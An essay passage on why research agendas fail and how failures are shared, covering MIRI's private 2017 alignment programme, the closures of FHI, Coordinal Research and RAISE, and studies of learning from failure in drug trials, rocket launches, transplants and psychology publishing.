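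Soares said the aim was "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted that the evidence for progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Even a reader who knew all the details might have struggled to tell whether the programme was on course. Soares was confident, though, and wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon.

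By then MIRI's general rule was to keep most results inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Soares predicted that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, hear less criticism from other scientists, and have trouble showing donors that its work deserved support. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment but did not expect to offset the loss of feedback or donations.

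In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had spent about $6 million that year, would soon have 20 people on its research team, and expected to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares described "steady progress", though slower than he had expected. He felt less confused each week, but he was disappointed to have spent so much time improving his own understanding when he had expected more exciting results by then. He still thought they would come reasonably soon.

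The fundraiser that accompanied this report brought in $601,120, short of its $1 million goal. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) suggested several possible reasons, including low cryptocurrency prices and changes to American tax law. Several donors had also told MIRI that they disagreed with its secrecy, or that they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other organisations they might support.

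A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it had moved staff out of the city during the pandemic. That figure also covers MIRI's many other projects, so outsiders cannot tell what the failed one cost.

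### Three possible causes and a deadline

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI implemented it badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. A better team or decades more work might still succeed, but only if the theory was sound. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, because even someone with access to all the evidence could not tell which part had failed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

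Outsiders have a little evidence about the implementation. In a discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a member of a later MIRI project recalled criticism from a researcher outside the team that would have made them leave sooner if they had heard it sooner. The main criticism was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. The private programme of 2017 was a different project, but it also gave outsiders few chances to point out problems. That makes poor implementation somewhat more plausible, although outsiders can't say how much more.

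Even a well-run programme might have needed longer. Soares wrote in 2019 that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. If the theory was right, four years of work may still have been unlikely to show it, which would make the failure weak evidence against the theory.

MIRI's leaders also stopped because they thought that AGI might be close, and that research that moved too slowly would be useless even if it was sound. This makes their decision harder for outsiders to interpret.

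Two researchers might agree that a programme has a 30 per cent chance of success and would take another 20 years. The first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI will take longer than that, so she puts the chance of a useful result at 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. The second puts the chance that AGI will take longer at 60 per cent, which makes a useful result 18 per cent likely. If another project has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the first researcher should switch to it and the second should not, although they disagree only about when AGI will arrive.

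A MIRI staff member later said that, as he understood it, Soares and Yudkowsky thought MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to affect whether humanity survived. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years away. Someone who expects AGI to take 40 years can accept everything MIRI reported about its research and still have good reason to continue the research.

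### Why the turn to policy says little about the research

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities and expected research to come after them. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI gave two reasons for this. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had reacted better than it expected to warnings about AI. The first is partly a judgement about research, but it covers the whole field and depends heavily on how soon a solution is needed. The second would have made campaigning more attractive even if MIRI's own research had gone fairly well. One staff member publicly disagreed with the new priorities and argued that, beyond the short term,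 research was still what MIRI could do best.

MIRI has kept to this course. Its plans for 2026, set out in an appeal to donors (MIRI, 2025), centred on communications and on working out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. The organisation had just over two years of reserves when it published *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). A year later it sought $6 million but raised about $1.8 million from some 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds. In June 2026 it reported further large gifts in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

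An organisation can outlast an idea that was wrong, so the money MIRI raised in 2025 doesn't show that its ideas survived the failure. Donors were mostly supporting a campaign, and they could do so whatever they thought of the research that began in 2017.

### What people took the failure to mean

Some readers thought that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. A MIRI employee corrected one of them online, explaining that the 2020 update was about scaling back the newer research and that work on agent foundations was continuing. Another employee later said that remote work and staff changes had slowed the agent foundations team, but that it had never stopped working.

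Some people either missed the correction or were not convinced by it. In 2024 a researcher who had once been on MIRI's payroll wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. The researcher thought this was a mistake, because any serious attempt at alignment would need a mathematical theory of agents. The researcher also thought MIRI had made important progress but could have done much more, and criticised it for being too much of an echo chamber, paying too little attention to earlier research and being poorly organised.

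This critic has a research programme in the same area, and so has reason to blame the organisation and defend the approach. It is also unclear which announcement the critic meant. After 2020, MIRI's leaders became publicly pessimistic about nearly all alignment research, including their own, and readers may have remembered that better than the narrower statement about one project.

Still, the employee's correction leaves open how far the failure should count against agent foundations. Soares had written in 2018 that the new work was "quite contiguous" with it, and that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new research either. Both approaches assumed that a small group could clear up basic confusions about intelligence before AGI arrived. The failure is some evidence against that assumption, but none against logical induction as mathematics, and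 very little against using mathematical theories of agents for some other purpose or over a longer period.

The MIRI staff member who explained the leaders' position also said he would like to see hundreds of people try hundreds of different approaches, including ones that seemed unlikely to succeed but would help a great deal if they did. He thought the field had too few such attempts.

Secrecy may have discouraged outsiders from proposing very unusual ideas. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people are afraid to do so because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something similar, failed, and either not bothered to write it up or kept it secret. The essay offers no data on how many people think this way, but the difficulty is real, because outsiders can't tell which ideas a secret failure should count against.

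Suppose there are ten unusual ideas, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being workable. MIRI privately tests one, using a method that would detect a workable idea 90 per cent of the time, and the idea fails. If MIRI announces which idea it tested, the chance for that idea falls to about 1 per cent, and the other nine stay at 10 per cent. If MIRI announces only that an idea failed, outsiders should lower all ten to about 9 per cent. Avoiding all ten would be an overreaction to such a small change, but an outsider who picks one at random has a one in ten chance of repeating the failed test.

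### Was it the right bet?

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called one research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing.

Sabien's comment is uncertain evidence about the programme that began in 2017, because he did not name the push he was describing and dated it to "2020/2021". He described an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea, which fits that programme, but MIRI's leaders had stopped focusing on it by the end of 2020. He may have misremembered the dates, or he may have meant something that MIRI tried while looking for a new plan.

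Even if he did mean that programme, calling it the right bet is a claim that its chances beforehand were good enough, given its cost and the alternatives. Failure alone can't refute that claim, and outsiders lack the information to check it. Another commenter had asked Sabien which of MIRI's failures were justifiable given what it knew at the time, and how it had divided its budget among them. Sabien replied that people at MIRI seemed to be about right when they estimated a project's chances of working out. He gave no figures, and he said he couldn't offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge future projects, because MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had tried before.

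Sabien said openly that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many strange things without justifying each at length, and that donors who wanted something more definite should give it less money. That may be a reasonable way to run an organisation, but it means donors have to trust MIRI's judgement of its own projects. In 2017 they could at least compare Soares's forecasts with his grades.

### Two closures with little to say about an idea

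Before concluding anything about an idea, an outsider should ask what stopped the work and whether that was more likely to happen if the idea was flawed than if it was sound. Slow progress is more likely when a theory is flawed, so MIRI's failure counts against its theory to some extent. A dispute with a host university is usually about as likely either way, in which case it is no evidence about the idea.

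The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, and it became one of the first academic groups to take dangers from advanced AI seriously. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* (2024) quotes the institute's explanation that it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring staff from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

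This is the institute's account, and members of the faculty might give a different one. Some of them may have thought poorly of its research, but that would only be an opinion for outsiders to weigh against others, since a hiring freeze does not test the institute's ideas. The institute also said that it had helped to start several fields, including AI alignment and AI governance. If so, its ideas no longer depended on its survival, and outsiders can judge them by what researchers elsewhere have done with them.

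Coordinal Research, a much smaller company, closed for several reasons. It set out to build a platform to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask the platform to repeat a paper's experiment with a particular change, and it would write the code, run the experiment and report the results. The company raised $125,000 in 2025, and its founder parted with one co-founder that October and another in January 2026.

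The founder then made a last attempt to show what the system could do. Its average score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, where 1 matches a reference solution. The computing cost about $30,000. But a friend who tried the public version could not work out how to use it. The founder was exhausted and decided to stop unless somebody paid for the work. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, turned down a request for $1 million because it thought the founder had too little research experience.

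None of this suggests that AI can't do safety research. The benchmark scores suggest it can, and co-founders can fall out over good ideas as easily as bad ones. But other people should take seriously what the founder now thinks, which is that large AI companies will build most tools like Coordinal's anyway, and faster than a small outside group can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made one of Coordinal's early tools unnecessary, and newer AI models soon matched or beat Coordinal's benchmark results.

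Coordinal tested two ideas that an outsider could easily confuse: that AI systems could automate safety research, and that a small independent company could speed this up. Its closure is some evidence against the second, because large companies are more likely to overtake a small one that has no lasting role. Even this evidence is limited, since Coordinal was short of money and staff, and its founder regretted not starting the benchmark work six to ten months earlier.

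### The course that another team made work

RAISE, a project to create an online course in AI safety, is a clearer example because another team later tried almost the same thing. Its founder had met many capable people who wanted to do AI safety research but couldn't find good teaching. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, the project lasted about two years and stopped in June 2019.

At first RAISE relied on volunteers to write its course material. More than 80 signed up, but most did not turn up consistently, so RAISE gradually began to pay people instead. It could afford about one full-time worker on a low wage and never had more than two months' money in reserve. The founder spent nearly all their time on administration and could not review much of what the others wrote. Production sped up after RAISE moved to the EA Hotel, where it could support about four full-time workers, and the team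 soon had a basic version of the course.

Then two funders turned the founder down, saying that they strongly agreed with the aim but that the course wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work. Separately, someone well connected in the field objected to the aim itself, arguing that AI safety needed better research more than it needed more researchers. When the founder quit, they were tired and out of money, and they also believed that the project mattered less than they had once thought.

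In November 2021 the founder added a note about a new course, Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals, which already looked likely to succeed. The Cambridge team used existing readings and concentrated on teaching them, while RAISE had tried to write everything itself. The founder was surprised that this was the main difference, rather than more money, time or senior staff. The founder thought using existing readings made a course far easier to produce, and was perplexed that nobody involved with RAISE had considered it.

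The Cambridge course is strong evidence that people could teach AI safety in this way, and that RAISE failed because of its approach. RAISE's closure in 2019 therefore didn't mean that such a course was impossible. There may have been more good material to choose from by 2021, which weakens the comparison. The objection about quality also still stands, because a course that runs well does not prove that its students go on to do useful research.

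RAISE's original postmortem contained sensible advice about volunteers, money and consulting experienced people, but did not mention the choice that the founder later considered decisive. The founder recognised it only by comparing RAISE with a team that had succeeded. A similar comparison would be hard for MIRI's 2017 programme, because another team would first need to know what MIRI had tried.

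## Do organisations change course after a failure, their own or someone else's?

Two years after closing the project, RAISE's founder worked out what had gone wrong by looking at another team. A failure helps a field more if other researchers hear of it while they can still change their plans. The best evidence on whether they then change them comes from drug companies, which often test similar drugs at the same time.

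### How drug companies react when a rival fails

In spring 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO drug and gave Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

A rival's failure gives a drug company reasons both to continue and to stop. Its own drug would earn more if it succeeded, because it would have one fewer competitor. But if the two drugs work the same way, the rival's failure also makes that success less likely.

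In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured which reason mattered more, using records of 10,639 projects from 1997 to 2014. Each project tested one drug for one disease in phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Regulators eventually approve the drug in only about 16 per cent of projects that start phase II.

He classified each rival's failure by whether the drug was for the same disease and whether it used the same technology, meaning it acted on the same molecule in the body in the same way. He then compared how often companies dropped related projects in the two quarters after each failure with how often they dropped projects for the same disease that had spent equally long in phase II but had no such recent news.

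| Rival drug that failed | Rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, different technology | No clear change |
| Different disease, same technology | 17 per cent higher |
| Same disease, same technology | 109 per cent higher |

Krieger reports a rise of 23 per cent for all failures with the same technology, whatever the disease. But his estimated coefficient of 0.274 implies a rise of about 32 per cent, since e^0.274 is about 1.32.

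Companies dropped projects at more than double the usual rate after the closest rivals failed, but they still continued most of them. On average, companies dropped 1.2 per cent of projects per quarter. At that rate, they would drop about 24 of 1,000 projects over two quarters, compared with about 50 after a close rival's failure.

Two drugs that work in the same way might fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects in their first six quarters of phase II. A typical trial lasts about ten quarters, so few of these companies would have had final results of their own. The effect of a close rival's failure was about the same among these projects. Companies had also not been dropping more projects in the three quarters before the news. Both results make learning the likelier explanation.

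Companies with drugs in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials, showed no clear reaction when rivals failed in phase II. Bayes' rule would predict this, since the companies already had much better evidence about their own drugs.

Krieger also simulated what would have happened if companies had not learned from one another. They would have dropped 129 fewer projects, and their phase II projects would have run for a combined 1,683 more quarters. An average trial lasts ten quarters and costs about $13 million, so the extra cost would have been

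(1,683 / 10) × $13 million ≈ $2.2 billion.

This is his estimate of the research spending that companies cancelled or moved elsewhere because of rivals' failures. It is rough because he had to assume that companies would have started the same projects anyway.

### Why other fields may react less

Drug companies can learn from a competitor's failures unusually easily. Companies register their trials publicly and usually announce when they drop a drug, and specialist services send alerts to subscribers. Databases list the disease each drug is meant to treat and the molecule it acts on, so a company can quickly see which failures are relevant. Trials are also expensive, so stopping one early saves a lot of money.

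Some failures still go unannounced. Krieger found "zombie" projects that companies listed for years without reporting further development. When he counted these as dropped, his results were similar.

Research agendas in AI safety have few of these advantages. MIRI never announced which ideas its private programme had tested. No database records which approaches rest on the same assumption, so each group must judge whether another group's failure applies to its own work. Some groups continued with methods related to sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's poor results, but nobody can say how many more would have continued without those results. The reaction in most fields is probably weaker than in Krieger's data, where even a failure with the same technology had a much smaller effect if the disease was different.

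Even in medicine, people can misjudge what a failure applies to. Solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug that failed in 2016, is an antibody that binds to amyloid, a protein that the enzyme BACE helps to produce. Krieger mistakenly describes it as a drug that blocks BACE. Solanezumab's failure is evidence against BACE drugs only to the extent that both approaches assume amyloid causes the disease.

### Was stopping the right decision?

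Krieger acknowledges that his estimates cannot show whether the extra decisions to stop were wise, because nobody finds out how a drug would have done once a company drops it.

If rivals' failures had lowered the chance of approval for those 129 projects from 16 to 8 per cent, stopping the projects would have deprived patients of about ten approved treatments. If the chance had fallen to 1 per cent, patients would have lost about one. The companies would have saved the same $2.2 billion on phase II trials in both cases, so stopping looks much better in the second.

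A change in American law provides some evidence about how disclosure affects companies' decisions. From 2007, companies had to publish detailed designs and results of their trials, including unsuccessful ones. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, compared diseases for which companies ran most of the trials with diseases for which academics ran more of them. The law should have made less difference to the second group, because academics had been disclosing more since 2004, when leading medical journals announced that they would require it. After the law, companies dropped more projects and started fewer new ones, especially for diseases where they ran most of the trials.

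Before 2007, a drug company was less likely to drop a project when others working on the same disease had dropped theirs, but afterwards it was more likely to. Hsu and colleagues think this is because, before 2007, companies knew little more than that a rival had stopped. Companies could infer that they had less competition, but not whether the rival's drug had failed for a reason that also applied to their own.

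The effects on companies and patients were mixed. Companies' investment followed their market value more closely, which economists treat as a sign of efficiency, and patients suffered fewer serious adverse events. But the number of active projects grew more slowly. Hsu and colleagues estimate that this slower growth left the burden of disease about 8 per cent higher than it could have been in one group of diseases, while better drugs reduced it by about 9 per cent in another. These estimates are rough because the diseases compared may have differed in other ways, so it is unclear whether the public gained overall.

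Companies that expect to learn from rivals may also decide to let them go first. Krieger thought this would be too costly in drug development, because a company loses patent time while it waits. But Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found signs of such waiting after American regulators tightened the reporting rules in 2017. Companies then reported the results of 75 per cent of unsuccessful phase II trials, up from 60 per cent, but the median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700.

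Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that costs or technology might also have changed around 2017. But they have more specific evidence that companies were waiting for each other's results. After the rule changed, but not before, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported their results. If every company waits for the others, there will be fewer failures to learn from.

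Krieger also worries that companies will crowd into the same technologies because they can learn from one another's trials. This chance to learn may counteract the effect in Kitcher's model, where competition for a prize drove some researchers away from the crowded method. Each company could be choosing sensibly while the industry tests too few ideas. Krieger suggests that governments could subsidise unusual lines of research to offset this.

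### What rocket launches seemed to show

A company changes direction when it drops a drug, but studies of how organisations learn from their own failures usually measure whether they do the same task better next time.

The best-known study of this question is Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's 2010 paper on orbital rocket launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, and they seemed to learn more from failure than from success. Madsen and Desai estimated that, a year later, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from a parameter in their statistical model, not from tests of what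 engineers remembered.

The space shuttle shows why failure might teach more than success. In 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA did little to investigate. The following year the same problem led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Madsen and Desai likewise found that organisations learned little from near misses.

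### How a standard method finds learning where there is none

Researchers who watched people at work came to a much less hopeful conclusion. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, for instance, found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their nurses dealt with every day. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, suspected that a common statistical method explained part of the disagreement.

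The method predicts the result of each attempt from the organisation's number of past successes and number of past failures. If organisations with more past failures are less likely to fail again, after allowing for their successes, researchers conclude that the organisations learned from failing.

Imagine an organisation that launches 12 rockets and never improves, so that every fourth rocket fails.

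| Launches | Past failures | Past successes before each launch | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Three successes, then a failure |

The number of past failures stays the same throughout each row, and only another failure can end the row. The failure therefore always comes when the number of past successes is at its highest for that row. Fitting the standard equation to these 12 launches by least squares gives

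chance of failure = −0.2 + 0.3 × (past successes) − 0.9 × (past failures).

Taken literally, the estimates mean that each success raises the next launch's chance of failure by 30 percentage points and each failure lowers it by 90. The organisation would seem to learn a great deal from failure and grow careless after success, although it has failed once in every four launches throughout. Real failures are less regular, but every run of successes between two failures still ends with a failure, so the same bias appears in random data.

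A second problem is that the usual tests of statistical significance no longer work, because a chance run of good or bad results stays in a running total for ever. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 attempts and a constant 1 per cent chance of failure. The tests should have produced a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, but did so closer to half the time.

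Bennett and Snyder then applied the standard method to records of American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. Hospitals seemed to learn from these deaths, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones.

They proposed counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. This method found no learning in random data, and it correctly measured an effect they had built into another set of simulated data. On about 111,600 real transplants from 1989 to 2011, it found no direct evidence of learning. A patient's risk of dying within a day was about 1.9 per cent if the hospital's previous patient had done so, compared with about 1.2 per cent otherwise. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

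This null result is good evidence against quick learning but not against slow learning. Bennett and Snyder looked back over no more than ten transplants, or roughly three months, since hospitals performed one about every nine days on average. A hospital that took a year to investigate a death and change its procedures would appear to have learned nothing. The records also did not identify the surgeons, so one surgeon could have learned from a death without it showing in the hospital's results.

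Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a version of the standard method. They did not reanalyse the launches, and they accept that differences between the studies' methods may reduce the bias. Rocket makers may well learn more from failure than from success, but Madsen and Desai's result is weak evidence of this unless a sounder method produces the same result. A later study of launches up to 2017, *Take Your Time?*, concludes that organisations generally learn more when they launch in quicker succession but do better to slow down after a recent failure. That finding doesn't settle how much they learn from failing.

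In 2026 Bennett and Snyder's paper won the best paper award from *Strategy Science*, the journal that had published it. The award committee pointed out, in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), that researchers who study experience with company mergers and alliances use the same kind of running totals, so some of their findings may also be wrong.

Even a sound study of launches or transplants would be little help in understanding how organisations choose research agendas. Rocket engineers can fix one part and launch again, and surgeons repeat much the same operation every few days. But a research organisation may spend several years trying an agenda once, and then has to choose a different one. It could become very good at correcting its experiments and still choose poor agendas.

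### What people take in after a failure

People tend to expect too much improvement after a failure. Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues found this in 11 studies, reported in *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024). Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024) gives some of the figures. Participants guessed that 58 per cent of law graduates who fail the bar exam pass on their second attempt, but only 35 per cent do. In another study, cancer nurses chose between two answers to a question, and those who were wrong were told so. Other nurses predicted that about 86 per cent of those who had been wrong would answer correctly when asked again, but only about half did, which is what guessing would produce.

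People who fail the bar exam were less likely to pass in the first place, so they could learn a lot from failing and still fail again. The bar exam figures therefore do not show that failing teaches people nothing. The nurses' results are better evidence of whether people learn from failure, because the nurses were tested on whether they had taken in one particular correction.

In a study reported in the online supplement to *The Exaggerated Benefits of Failure*, 96 per cent of 251 managers at a virtual conference expected people to learn more from a three-question quiz if they got one answer wrong than if they got all three right. But when 200 other people took the quiz, those with one wrong answer averaged 2.40 out of 3 on a later test, compared with 2.73 for those with none.

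That quiz came from earlier experiments by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, who had concluded that people "tune out" when they fail. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated these experiments and tested whether two changes would help people learn. They asked 520 people, recruited online, to guess which of two symbols in an invented script stood for, say, an animal. Whatever they chose, some people were told that all three of their guesses were right and others that all three were wrong. Since there were only two options, being told "wrong" also revealed the right answer. A second round tested what they had learned about the same symbols.

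In the first experiment, half the participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer in the test, while the others started with the full amount and lost 50 cents for each mistake. Both groups received the same payment for the same score. In the second experiment, half the participants also saw the correct answer after each guess.

| Condition | Test score after "wrong" | Test score after "right" |
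|---|---|---|
| Earned money for correct answers | 52% | 88% |
| Lost money for mistakes | 70% | 79% |
| Did not see the correct answer | 62% | 86% |
| Saw the correct answer | 75% | 85% |

People who had failed and stood only to earn money learned almost nothing, scoring close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The gap between learning from failure and learning from success was much smaller when people could lose money or saw the correct answer, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. The evidence that showing the answer reduced the gap is weaker, because the direct test was significant only after Keith and colleagues allowed for differences in personality and attitudes to mistakes. People did not learn more from failure than from success in any condition.

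Keith and colleagues doubt that such a task closely resembles failure at work. A wrong guess about an invented symbol is nobody's fault, and anonymous participants may not have cared much. People who were confident may be keener to find out why they were wrong, and researchers who have spent years on an agenda are often confident. They also have reputations and jobs to lose, which might make them pay more attention but also gives them a reason to deny failure.

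According to Kellogg Insight, a study by Yang Wang, Ben Jones and Dashun Wang found that scientists who narrowly missed an important grant went on to achieve more than those who narrowly won one. But narrowly missing a grant is hardly evidence against a scientist's idea, so the study is about persisting after a setback and does not show that scientists recognise when to change course.

Research projects rarely provide the kind of correction that helped in the second experiment. With only two symbols to choose from, learning that one is wrong is enough to work out the right one, but a failed research agenda may leave dozens of alternatives, and the team may not have thought of the best one.

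## Why do failures go unreported, and what gets them shared?

A team that has run out of ideas can still help others by telling them what it tried. Krieger's data suggest that drug companies would listen, since they often drop a project after a close rival's project fails. But a company that discovers a dead end may be better off if its rivals don't know about it.

### Why a company hides a dead end

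*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) explains this with a model of two companies and two lines of research. The risky line leads either to a very valuable discovery or to a dead end, and at first nobody knows which. The safe line leads to a discovery that certainly exists but is worth less. Only the first company to make a discovery profits from it. Both companies start on the risky line because its expected value is higher.

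Each company discovers at a random time whether a line of research leads to a valuable discovery or a dead end, though the stronger company tends to find out sooner. A company that makes a valuable discovery patents it, so its rival learns of it. If the company reaches a dead end, its rival sees nothing and cannot tell which line the company works on next.

Suppose the weaker company finds that the risky line of research is a dead end. It will move to the safe line either way, so it only has to decide whether to tell its rival. If it tells, the rival moves too and they race for the safe discovery. If it keeps quiet, it has the safe line to itself until the rival also finds the dead end.

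Akcigit and Liu chose figures to resemble the drug industry. The safe discovery is worth $87 million and costs $63 million on average to make, which leaves $24 million. The weaker company makes discoveries at a rate of 2.6 per cent a month and the stronger at 6.5 per cent, and both discount future money by 0.4 per cent a month. If they race, the weaker company's expected profit is

0.026 / (0.026 + 0.065 + 0.004) × $24 million ≈ $6.6 million.

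If the weaker company switches without telling its rival, its expected profit is about $11.1 million. It therefore gains about $4.5 million by staying silent, while its rival spends about $4 million a month on the dead end. The stronger company has the same reason to stay silent if it finds the dead end first. Akcigit and Liu estimate that this wasted work lasts an average of 9.6 months for the weaker company and 11.4 for the stronger.

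### How silence can put a company off a good idea

Secrecy also does harm when the risky line is good. In the model, dead ends and valuable discoveries take equally long to find on average, so the weaker company learns nothing from its own lack of results. It does learn from its rival's silence, because the rival would have patented a valuable discovery but kept quiet about a dead end. The longer the weaker company goes without hearing of a patent, the more likely a dead end seems.

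If p is the prior probability that the line is good, λ is the rival's monthly rate of discovery and t is the number of silent months, the posterior is

p / (1 + (1 − p)λt).

With p = 0.17 and λ = 0.065, the posterior falls to about 0.06 after 36 months. A discovery on the risky line would be worth $1.4 billion, so the line's expected value has fallen from about $240 million to about $80 million. The weaker company then gives up and moves to the safe line.

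The weaker company may be wrong to leave the risky line, because there is still about a one in three chance that its rival has no result either, in which case the line is as promising as it was at the start. If the companies shared what they knew, both would stay on the line until one of them learned whether it worked. AI safety researchers who avoid an unusual idea because they imagine that MIRI has secretly tried it are in a similar position to the weaker company.

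With secrecy, the two companies together spend an average of 14.9 years and $499 million on risky research for each successful drug. With full sharing, they would spend 11 years and $382 million. Nearly all the financial loss comes from work on known dead ends. But Akcigit and Liu point out that their calculation leaves out consumers, who wait longer for the drug when a company gives up early.

### Paying companies to report dead ends

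Akcigit and Liu also work out how to get the companies to report dead ends. Each company deposits money with a mediator, and the first to report a dead end receives a payment from its rival's deposit. The payment has to be worth more than the head start on the safe line that a company would get by staying silent, and large enough that the company reports at once instead of waiting a few months.

If the safe line would yield a $10 million profit, the cheapest scheme pays $4.7 million to the weaker company for reporting a dead end, or $1.8 million to the stronger one. The weaker company gets more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. The scheme prevents an expected loss of $22 million. Even if the safe line yielded only $1, secrecy would cause a loss of $19.3 million, and payments of 50 and 20 cents would prevent it. A company will hide a dead end for a very small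 advantage because it doesn't bear the cost of its rival's wasted work.

The companies need a mediator because a buyer cannot judge a piece of information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay for it after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

Akcigit and Liu say that their scheme is not practical as it stands, because the right payments depend on details of the model. The scheme also requires a company to prove that it has found a dead end. An impossibility proof would do that, but most failed projects had a substantial chance of missing a solution even if one existed. A funder that paid for every reported dead end would encourage teams to give up early and describe half-tested ideas as hopeless. It would be better to pay for thorough tests, whatever the result.

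### Do academics and non-profits have the same reasons?

Academics often compete for credit much as companies compete for patents. Akcigit and Liu give the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked secretly for eight years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He published an old paper every six months so his colleagues would not guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in the proof, he refused to make the flawed version public, in case somebody else repaired it first.

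They contrast him with Timothy Gowers, who invited other mathematicians to work on a hard problem together on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people wrote more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem. Everyone could see which ideas had already failed. These are two hand-picked stories, but they show that people in the same profession can treat failures very differently depending on how they expect to share the credit.

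In the model, a company hides a dead end only because it wants a head start on something else. A non-profit group that simply wants somebody to solve the problem should be glad when other groups move to a better idea. But it may worry that funders will read about its failure and give the next grant to someone else. The model doesn't include funders or reputations, so paying for dead ends might not remove that worry. Reporting a dead end also takes no effort in the model, whereas researchers have to find time to write a paper and persuade a journal to accept it.

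### How many null results go missing?

Psychologists have measured the gap by comparing ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the procedure. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the editors accept the plan, they promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan and the evidence supports their conclusions. Reviewers check both once the study is finished.

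Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 per cent of the standard papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than null ones, probably explains only part of this difference. According to figures in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. If 44 per cent of all psychology studies had positive results and psychology had the same publication rates, about 62 per cent of published results would be positive. For publication bias alone to raise that share to 96 per cent, psychologists would have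 to leave about 97 per cent of their null results unpublished.

Some psychologists may instead turn null results into positive ones, by trying several analyses or rewriting the hypothesis to fit the data. Chambers and Tzavella also suggest two innocent explanations. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports because they know the journal will publish the result, and those who choose this format may already be more careful than others.

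Machine learning has a similar problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations for fluid flow. In 93 per cent of them, the researchers said their method was better than traditional ones, but 79 per cent of those claims depended on a weak baseline. The reviewers, McGreivy and Hakim, concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse. Someone who read only these articles would greatly overestimate how often machine learning outperforms traditional methods.

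### What researchers say about their own null results

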